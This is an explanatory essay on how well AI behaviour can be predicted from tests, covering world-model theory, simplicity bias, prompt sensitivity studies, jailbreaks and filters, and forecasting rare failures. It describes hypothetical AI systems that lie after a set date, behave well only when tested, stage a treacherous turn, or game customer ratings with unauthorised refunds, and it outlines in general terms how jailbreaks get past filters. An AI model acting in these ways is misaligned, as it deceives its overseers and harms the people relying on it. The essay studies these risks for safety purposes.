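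The paper's main theorem generalises this. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when some other decision is better even in the least favourable comparison that the data allow. In the example, the worst case for treatment 1 minus the best case for treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The worst case for treatment 0 minus the best case for treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the hospital can't rule out either treatment.

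The answer would be different if a blood pressure of 1 had been common among the original patients. Suppose 90% of them had it, and the success rates at that blood pressure were the same as before. Treatment 1 would then have a benefit of at least 0.9, while treatment 0 could reach at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The hospital could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0, even though it had never watched the AI treat anyone who took the second drug. With these success rates, the hospital can make this prediction whenever more than two-thirds of the original patients have a blood pressure of 1.

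The hospital in this example at least knows what the second drug does. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the old data contain. Partial information about the change can help, but it may not be enough. In one version of the example, the hospital knows that 90% of a group of older patients have a blood pressure of 1, but not why, and the data still don't rule out either treatment. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible world models, which is a good reason to test in varied conditions.

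These results rest on strong assumptions. The AI has to understand the effects of its decisions in the original setting, always choose the option with the highest expected benefit, and pursue the same benefit that the observer measures. Most of these assumptions make the observer's task easier. When the AI's predictions could be slightly wrong, the two worst-case comparisons fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. When the AI instead pursued a measure of health closely related to the intended one, they fell to −0.64 and −0.82. With no known link between the two measures, the observer could learn nothing from the old data about the AI's next choice.

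It is less clear whether language models have world models at all, as the dispute over the Othello network showed, but there is a theoretical argument that capable agents must have something like one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier proof that anyone who can set a sufficiently general agent many different goals can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its actions. The approximation improves as the goals require more planning. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if the agent is not reliably competent at those goals, the reconstructed model can be false and still explain the agent's behaviour. Rare events are especially difficult, as snow was for the self-driving car.

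### Honest until a certain date

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a much more sweeping argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Truthful answers in tests before that date fit both rules equally well. The date has now passed, but the same argument can be made with a later one. Arvan concludes that safety tests can offer only an illusion of safety, and that researchers who try to align language models are attempting the impossible.

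Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a narrower version of this claim, that a finite set of tests can only narrow the explanations of a model's good behaviour to a group that all predict the same test results. He also trained a small Llama model to comply when its input showed explicit signs of a test, to show that such models can exist. Tests can still find failures and measure how a model behaves in the conditions they cover.

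Arvan's example closely resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if first observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet nobody expects emeralds first observed after that date to be blue. The same problem applies to any prediction from experience. For example, the evidence that a medicine is safe fits equally well with the claim that it is safe only until the end of the year.

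Arvan's argument applies equally to bridges and medicines, so it can't show that AI is especially unpredictable. It also weakens Arvan's own proposal to control AI as societies control people, through policing and social incentives. These methods work only if people and machines that responded to incentives in the past continue to do so. Arvan is right that tests alone can't prove that a model will stay honest. But engineers don't need proof to prefer one explanation to another, and they usually have evidence besides test results.

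Some of this extra evidence comes from how language models work. A model with fixed weights can respond to the date only if the date, or some clue to it, is in its context, so testers can write a future date into the prompt and observe how the model responds. They can't give a model real power over critical infrastructure by writing it into the prompt. They can simulate that power, as Arvan acknowledges, but must then judge whether the simulation is close enough to the real thing.

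### Why some explanations are more likely than others

If training picked rules at random, a model would probably be misaligned, because far more harmful rules than harmless ones fit any set of tests. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested what training does instead. They gave small neural networks tasks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 different inputs. They trained the networks on 64 of these and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, ways to answer the other half while fitting the training half perfectly. A program that chose among them at random would do no better than guessing on the other half.

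The networks did much better than guessing when the correct rule was simple, because a simple rule corresponds to far more settings of the weights than a complicated one. The number of possible rules roughly doubles with each extra bit needed to describe them, but the probability that random weights produce any one of those rules roughly halves. These effects roughly cancel out, so the complicated rules don't outweigh the simple ones despite being far more numerous. When the researchers changed the starting weights in a way that weakened this bias towards simplicity, the networks made more mistakes on the simpler tasks. All the networks did badly on very complicated tasks.

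This gives a partial reply to Arvan. A rule with an arbitrary date in it takes longer to describe than the same rule without one, so a network is less likely to learn the dated rule if nothing in the training data supports the date. But what counts as simple depends on the language of the description, and "grue" would look simple in a language that had it as a basic word. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, argues that philosophers have to define simplicity together with what people can measure directly. Researchers can at least find out by experiment which rules a neural network's design favours, as Mingard and colleagues did, but the favoured rule may still be wrong. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible task, and Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in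 AI*, describe these theorems as a formal version of Goodman's puzzle. A bias towards simplicity helps only because many real tasks have simple patterns.

Simplicity can also favour a harmful rule. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a simple solution U that is misaligned and a more complicated solution V that is what the developers intended. In an idealised form of learning, the odds between them are approximately

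log(odds of U over V) ≈ n(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ is a solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose U's average error is 0.01 higher than V's, but its complexity is 10 lower. The formula favours U until there are about 9,000 examples, then favours V because accuracy matters more. If both fit the training data equally well, more data of the same kind never favours V. Real training only resembles this idealised process, so the formula is a warning and can't be used to predict what a particular model will learn.

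The bank could face this kind of problem even if the rules didn't involve strange dates. If customers reward true answers during training, "say what is true" and "say what customers like to hear" may fit the data about equally well. Nobody knows in general which rule is simpler for a network. The two rules would lead to different answers when a customer asked whether a bad investment was a good idea.

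Knowing how a model was trained can help developers work out which of these rules it follows. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers need to understand how patterns in the data shape a network's internal workings, because two networks with the same training scores can reach their answers in different ways. If some customers in the bank's training examples disliked a true answer and the developers rewarded it anyway, the rule about pleasing customers no longer fits. If a human supervisor was present in every training example that involved money, the developers have a specific reason to worry about what the chatbot will do without one.

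Evidence from inside a model can help testers distinguish between rules that produce the same outputs. Srivastava analyses a probe, a simple program that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a hidden condition is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time, whether or not the condition is present, then by his formula about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. However, the testers need a probe for the right condition and samples that reflect real use. Arvan correctly objects that internal measurements are also a finite set of observations, but like other scientific evidence, they can still make one explanation much more likely than another.

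### What changes when an AI has more options

An older argument gives a more specific reason for concern. Arbital calls it a "context disaster" when an AI that behaves well while weak or confined causes harm once it becomes more capable or has more freedom. The article distinguishes substantive reasons to think a particular change matters from general scepticism, which would also cast doubt on whether electrons will have the same mass next year.

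The main reason is that a larger set of options can have a different best option. In Arbital's example, programmers build an AI to make people smile. While it can do little except the tasks they give it, the best way to produce smiles is to do those tasks well. Once it has many more options, it could produce more smiles by giving people heroin. The AI's goal and its method of choosing have stayed the same. If U is the quantity the AI maximises and V is what people actually value, then

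V(best option for U in the small set) > 0

V(best option for U in the large set) < 0

A search for the highest U also tends to find the options where U exaggerates V the most, and a larger set of options usually contains worse exaggerations. Correcting individual failures may not solve the problem, because if the programmers forbid one harmful way to produce smiles, the AI may later find another.

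The article also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI recognises that its goals differ from its programmers' and behaves as they want until they can no longer stop it. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good goals, because an AI with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well. A treacherous turn requires an AI that can recognise the difference in goals and plan around it, whereas the problem of extra options can arise without deception.

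Suppose the bank trained its chatbot to get high ratings from customers. While the chatbot could only write messages, giving helpful answers would be a good way to get high ratings. With access to the payment system, it might get higher ratings by refunding fees that customers owed. Unlike Arvan's arbitrary date, this possibility gives the bank something specific to test. The bank can connect the chatbot to a copy of the payment system with imaginary money and check for unjustified refunds.

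The argument is weaker for systems that don't consistently maximise anything. A language model that has learned to write like a helpful bank employee may keep acting like one when it gets new tools. Arbital presents the formulas as descriptions of what could go wrong and accepts that mathematics alone doesn't settle whether good behaviour will carry over.

### Proofs that prediction is impossible

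*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) tries to prove by contradiction that AI is unpredictable in principle. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person.

This argument concerns exact predictions of specific actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, knew that it would try to win but not which moves it would choose. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, but he worries that knowing the outcome is not enough, because a goal can be reached in many ways and most have harmful side effects. Even so, a forecaster may be able to rule out a certain kind of harm, as in the marketing speech example. The later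 survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy lists the result as proved, but treats the definition of "superhuman" as open to question.

Other claims rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why this applies to safety. Suppose somebody had written a perfect safety checker. A programmer could then build an AI that runs the checker on its own code, does something harmful if the checker approves it, and behaves well if the checker rejects it. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

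The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not rule out checking a particular program. One that only prints "hello", for example, is easy to check. A language model with fixed weights and maximum input and reply lengths is also checkable in principle. It always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a tester could run it on each one and examine every reply it might give.

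In practice, there are far too many inputs to check. If each position can hold any of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Engineers can instead prove something about many inputs at once, for example by dividing the inputs into regions so that the network follows a single formula in each region, like the three cases of the two-unit network. But large networks can have far too many regions for this.

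An AI agent that runs a language model in a loop, writing to external files and reading them back, may have no fixed limit on its memory or running time. Checking the model on every possible input would then not cover everything the agent might do. Rice's theorem applies to such agents as a class, so no general method can determine for every agent whether it will ever behave in a given way. Real computers have limited memory, which makes this possible in principle, but a memory of only one million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to check one by one.

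Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a checker could in principle verify one fixed, finite system. He proves that no single algorithm can do this for every finite system, or decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it rewrites its own code. His conclusions about AGI depend on defining it as a system that can keep modifying itself without limit. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed after release falls outside that definition, although a developer who retrains it would need to check it again. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that any fixed system of proof will also fail on some individual cases that contain more information than the system can handle, however much computing power is available.

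A problem is undecidable if no single method gives the right answer in every case. A method could still be right about 99.9% of the prompts that a bank's customers send, so these results don't show that AI behaviour is unpredictable in the everyday sense. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* comes close to drawing that conclusion when it argues, from theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Brcic and Yampolskiy draw the more careful conclusion that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security, and they warn that some impossibility theorems have hidden assumptions that limit their use.

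### Building in properties that can be checked

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so developers can try to avoid the problem by restricting which programs they build. Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They also want every AI system to be guaranteed to stop after a limited number of steps, for example because a counter shuts it down. This guarantee means that a checker can always examine the finished output, although it does not make the system safe.

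Their simplest design adds a filter in which a separate program, the judge, checks each of the model's outputs before it takes effect. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge always accepts. The designers can then prove, without predicting anything about the model, that every output that takes effect satisfies the judge. The bank could use a filter to block any transfer above €100 or to an account that the customer has not approved. If the filter works correctly and the chatbot has no other route to the payment system, both limits hold for all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

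The filter takes extra time and may block useful actions along with harmful ones. Writing the judge is the greater difficulty, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Programmers can easily turn a €100 limit into a rule that a computer can apply, and they can check a quoted interest rate against a database, at least if the chatbot states it plainly. They have no comparable rule for whether financial advice is in a customer's interest. If they used another language model as the judge, they would have to predict how that model behaves in new contexts too.

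## Why are good prompts and jailbreaks found by trial and error?

The bank's engineers have to write the chatbot's instructions, and perhaps another set for a second model that judges its replies. They have no theory for working out which wording will lead to the fewest mistakes, so they write several versions, try each on a set of customers' questions and keep the one that does best. Practitioners call this prompt engineering. People who want the chatbot to break its rules also try one input after another, looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

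*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, says that small details of a prompt can matter a great deal for no obvious reason, and that language models are "being cajoled, not programmed". According to *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), prompt engineers often don't understand why their methods work and don't try to find out. The paper contrasts this with "prompt science", in which researchers look for regularities that other people can test. One example is the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's accuracy on maths problems.

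### How much does wording matter?

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of changing a prompt's formatting, such as spacing and capital letters, without changing its meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, varied by as much as 76 percentage points.

The scoring method accounts for much of the variation in studies of this kind. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same benchmark questions in 12 prompt templates. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

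*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a similar problem. The study's scoring program read only the first character of each reply, which was normally the letter of the chosen answer. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, replies began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the program marked them wrong. Better scoring of the same replies raised accuracy by 61 to 67 points on average.

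Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their data support this for average scores, but less so for single questions. Human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the science questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a harder benchmark of graduate-level science.

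*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using several kinds of change that left the correct answer the same. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
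| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These drops are much smaller than 76 points, although the measurements are not directly comparable. Typos still lowered the commercial models' scores about as much as the open models' scores. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made some questions easier to read.

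Models that reason at length before answering can be very stable. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt contained only the question and a short introduction, another told the model it was an expert and gave it a step-by-step method, and a third demanded a single letter as the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on these prompts, in that order. But wording has little room to matter when a model gets nearly everything right, and reasoning doesn't always help much. Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos and similar errors only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

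Models' moral judgements have also changed little when prompts were reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) found that five recent models gave the same verdict on at least 9 of 10 pairs of reworded scenarios. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 rewritten prompts.

The results are less stable for open-ended writing. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how unusual the structure of a model's output is, and repeats the test with six wordings of the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.1 to 5.1. Claude scored higher with four of the wordings, and GPT-6 Astra with the other two.

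Sensitivity has therefore shrunk most on questions with a clear answer that the model can nearly always find. Size alone does not reliably predict sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive, while Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link among ten models with 1 to 8 billion weights. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) adds that the examples in a prompt need less care with later models, but that these models can still be sensitive to the requested output format or the available tools.

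### "Please" and "I order you"

Researchers at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs have tested several popular tips for writing prompts. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 questions from GPQA. Some prompts began with "Please answer the following question" and others with "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers asked every question 100 times with each wording.

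The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 runs was the same with either phrase. The share it answered correctly in most runs differed by 4 percentage points, which could have been chance. But on one question its success rate was 61 points higher with one phrase, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other phrase. At least 20 of the 198 questions showed a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the choice of phrase had no effect, about two questions would have shown such a difference.

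A third wording, an instruction to give the answer in a fixed format, had a more regular effect. It raised the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points but hardly changed the share it got right in most runs, so it mainly made the results more consistent.

The Wharton group then tested threats and tips, after Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when threatened. According to Aktagon's summary of the work, *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026), the researchers compared nine additions to the prompt on five models, with nearly 5,000 runs per prompt for each model. The additions included an offer of a trillion dollars and a threat to report the model to HR. Search Engine Journal reports that, as with politeness, the additions had no effect on overall scores but did affect performance on some individual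 questions.

*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that give the model a role. Telling the model it was a world-class physics expert did not reliably improve its accuracy, but telling it that it was a toddler or a layperson often lowered it. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that such roles matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. Guides from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still often recommend them. A role may be useful to set the tone of a reply, which these accuracy tests did not measure.

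Step-by-step instructions greatly improved older models' answers, but they help reasoning models less because those models already work through a problem before answering. In Ku's experiment, the prompt with the expert role and step-by-step method made no significant difference to any model's overall score, and slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on logical reasoning.

A simple formula describes what happened with "Please". For a wording w and a question q,

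success rate = average + A(w) + B(q) + C(w, q)

A is the general advantage of the wording, B reflects how easy the question is, and C depends on the particular combination of wording and question. For the two phrases in the Wharton experiment, A was close to zero and C was sometimes very large. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) measured the same kind of effect in four models on a range of tasks. The combination of phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability on single examples, and one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on every example.

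An engineer can estimate A by testing a wording on many questions. But C has a separate value for every pair, and the engineer cannot measure it for a question no customer has asked yet. So the bank can find instructions that work well on average without knowing whether they will help or hurt the next customer.

These effects are different from the randomness of sampling. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that ranked genes from experimental results. When the researchers repeated either of two similar prompts, the models gave very similar lists each time, but the lists differed between the two prompts. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference may have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

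### Details that should not matter

A customer might mention a bad morning before asking a chatbot about a loan. Ideally, this would change the chatbot's tone but not its advice. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of influence in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They took the idea from psychology experiments in which people seemed more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

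The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out anything as serious as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty. They then put each story before a moral choice, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and used the word "Later" to separate the two. Their measure was

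p(follow the rule) / [p(follow the rule) + p(break the rule)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each option.

Unpleasant stories lowered this measure in all four models tested, though not always significantly. The largest drop, in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, averaged more than 30 percentage points, even though the right choice was clear. Much of that drop came from adding any story at all, since pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the measure for the Llama model. The difference between an unpleasant story and a neutral one was at most about 10 points.

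Three of the four models were small. The stories had weaker effects on the fourth, GPT-4.1, and made no significant difference to its judgements of other people's behaviour. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in two of the small ones. Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. When asked what to do, one model instead predicted what somebody would probably do, reasoning that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood and so affected the decision.

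Irrelevant information can also change many answers while barely changing average accuracy. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant statements to logic puzzles turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

### Why there is no formula for a good prompt

In the network with two units, the effect of one input depended on the other. Words in a prompt combine in a similar way, and Qin and colleagues measure these combinations. Their example is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Let v be a score for how strongly the model favours the correct next word, namely log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of that word. The researchers hide different words and run the model each time. The joint effect of "green" and "hand" is

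I = v(both) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

If the four scores are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the joint effect is 1.6, so most of the score comes from having the two words together. Similar formulas apply to larger groups of words, and all the effects add up exactly to the model's score.

In one case, a model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. It correctly chose dogs, but when the researchers changed the word "Answers" in the template to "ANSWERS", it chose chickens. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, while that of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed. In other cases the model's answer stayed the same, but most of the important joint effects still reversed or changed by more than a factor of two.

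This method explains an answer only after the engineer has run the prompt, so it does not predict the answer. The full calculation runs the model once for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of n words, which means 1,024 runs for ten words and about a billion for 30. Qin and colleagues also found that larger models mainly stabilise the effects of small groups of words, while effects that involve many words at once remain the most sensitive.

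*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its value and slope at that point. This can help explain why two similar prompts lead to different outputs. But an engineer would first need to run the model on a nearby prompt to measure the value and slope, and the estimate becomes less reliable for prompts less similar to that one.

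Asking a language model for the best wording does not remove the need for trial and error. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could write variations of a prompt but could not tell which would work best.

### Automatic search

A computer can do the trial and error faster than a person. Suppose the bank starts with the instruction "Answer the customer's question accurately". A program proposes 20 variations by swapping words or asking a language model for paraphrases. It runs the chatbot with each variation on 200 questions whose answers the bank knows, and scores each variation. It then makes new variations of the best few and tests those, repeating the process until the scores stop improving or the budget runs out. Sadrieh describes a method that replaces words one at a time, in an order based on how much each word affects the score.

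The winning prompt can look arbitrary because the program selects prompts only by their score, not by whether the wording makes sense to a person. There may also be many good prompts with different wordings, so which one the program finds depends on where the search began and which variations it happened to try.

Luck also plays a part. Suppose 100 wordings all have a true success rate of 70%, and the program tests each on 100 questions. If chance decides which questions each wording gets right, the standard error of each score is

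√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

The best of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the average, or about 81%. The winner would appear to be 11 points better than average even though it was no better. The bank can detect this by testing the winner on new questions, where its score should fall back to about 70%.

Even a prompt that really is better may work only for one model. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked on one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked on another. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* warns that a prompt that works with one version of a model may do worse or fail completely with the next. The bank would therefore have to repeat at least some of the search whenever its supplier updated the model.

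People still contribute to the search. In a case study in *The Prompt Report*, combining an automatic method with human revision gave the best results. A person can reject a prompt that scores well because of a quirk in the test questions, and can add a rule that those questions don't test.

Developers can also train the model to depend less on wording, usually by training it on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that different phrasings pushed 57% of the weights in conflicting directions during this training, so some of the changes cancelled out. When the training could adjust all the weights, methods that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variability on single examples, with little loss of overall accuracy.

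### Testing with many wordings

A model's score can depend on how a prompt is worded, so a score from a single prompt is weak evidence of small differences between models. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark, then made one change to the prompts and ranked the models again. The order changed in 63% of cases. A developer who wants to compare two models can test both with the same set of wordings and report the average, the range and the worst result for each.

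The average still doesn't show how results on individual questions change with the wording. Suppose the bank tests ten wordings of its instructions on the same questions, and the model answers 5% of them wrongly under each wording. If all ten wordings fail on the same questions, the model answers the other 95% correctly under every wording. If no two wordings fail on the same question, it does so for only 50%. The average accuracy is 95% in both cases, so the bank also needs to record how often each question's result changes between wordings.

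The same advice applies when a language model does the grading. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested eight versions of the instructions for a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 decides which of two replies is better. Overall results could be similar across versions, but only 162 of 496 prompts had the same outcome under all eight. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and some would probably have occurred even if the same instructions had been run again.

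Customers choose their own words, so the test should include their phrasings as well as the engineers'. The bank would predict next month's failures better from a few hundred real questions, with their typos and irrelevant details, than from the same number of neat paraphrases. It would still not learn much about what people deliberately looking for a failure might find.

### Jailbreaks

Before release, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, usually with many examples of requests and suitable replies. These examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The model might learn to refuse requests for dangerous information, or to refuse only requests that resemble the examples. As with Arvan's two rules about honesty, both rules could fit all the training data.

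The model's general abilities make this gap larger. It has learned from trillions of tokens to interpret text in many forms, and the safety examples cover far fewer forms. The model may therefore interpret a harmful request in an uncovered form well enough to answer it, but not refuse it. Training a model to refuse also does not necessarily remove the information it would need to answer.

Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Like prompt engineers, red-teamers cannot calculate from an input's wording whether it will work. They know from experience which approaches are worth trying, but they still have to try them. A jailbreak may work for one forbidden request and fail for another, much as "Please" helped on some questions and hurt on others. The results of a red-teaming exercise therefore depend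 on who took part, how long they had and which ideas occurred to them.

When somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer can train the model to refuse it, or add a filter that blocks such prompts before they reach the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains that companies often prefer a filter because it is cheaper and quicker than retraining. Either way, the developer starts with the known input and perhaps some variations. The fix may also work on related inputs, but the developer has to test this. A fix can also block harmless requests that look similar, which limits how broad the developer can make it.

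Attackers have an advantage because they need only one input that works, while developers have to guard against every such input. But developers can study failed attempts, change the system without warning and close the accounts of people who keep attacking it.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

According to Quanta Magazine, cryptographers have proved that a filter outside a language model will always leave some vulnerability if it uses less computing power than the model. Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, says the result shows that developers cannot make a model safe from the outside without understanding how it works inside.

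The assumption about computing power holds for most real filters, because a filter has to check every prompt quickly and cheaply. A bank could use a filter as powerful as the chatbot, but this would cost much more. The theorem would then no longer guarantee a weakness, although there could still be one.

The theorem shows that harmful inputs can get past the filter, but not how many can or how long an ordinary attacker would need to find one. A filter that stops nearly all attackers may still be worth having. The theorem also concerns filters that try to recognise harmful requests, whereas the bank's limit of €100 per transfer checks the payment itself and does not have to interpret the prompt.

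### What developers can predict

Some kinds of instruction have the same effect in almost any wording. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested requests to consider several approaches, to think deeply or to be as certain as possible. All four paraphrases of each request increased the amount of reasoning in every model. Other instructions of the same length hardly changed it, and five ways of asking for limited effort reduced it by 7% to 15%. A company that pays per token could use these results to forecast how a new instruction will affect its costs.

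Developers can also direct red-teamers to the broad kinds of input that deserve most attention, such as requests in a form that the model can interpret but that is rare in its safety training, and text that the model can interpret better than the filter can. This narrows the search but does not identify which particular inputs will work.

The chance of success over repeated attempts follows a simple rule if the attempts are independent. If each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

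1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. An attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average for the first success. If a fix made success ten times rarer, the average would rise to 10,000. A developer can measure this effort in attempts or hours of skilled work to compare versions of a system.

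For this forecast, the developer needs a separate estimate for each kind of request, because the average success rate is not enough. Suppose half of all forbidden requests succeed once in 500 attempts and the other half never succeed. The average is again 1 in 1,000, but after 5,000 attempts on each request, about 50% of the requests will have succeeded, rather than 99%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts than the formula suggests.

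Estimating the success rate p requires special methods when successes are very rare, and the estimate applies only to attempts like those in the sample. A developer who expects a million such attempts and estimates a success rate of 1 in 100,000 should plan for about ten successes, without knowing which attempts will succeed.

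## How well do tests before release forecast failures after it?

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have about a 1% chance of seeing this failure. If the public then holds a billion conversations, the failure will happen about 1,000 times, even if the chatbot and the mix of conversations are the same as in the test. To have a 95% chance of finding the failure, the testers would need to hold about 3 million conversations and have a person or a program check every reply.

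### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from a small sample of prompts if they measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, not only whether it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) build a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's replies vary by chance, so a prompt that it refuses once might still get a harmful reply in one of every 5,000 attempts. The researchers call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability, p. Prompts with p = 1/5,000 and p = 1/50,000,000 would both almost certainly pass a single trial, although the first is 10,000 times as likely to cause a failure.

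Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. With 1,000 test prompts, a developer can estimate Q(100) and, more roughly, Q(1,000), but judging the worst of 100,000 prompts requires Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues fill the gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the theory predicts that among the highest scores

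log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

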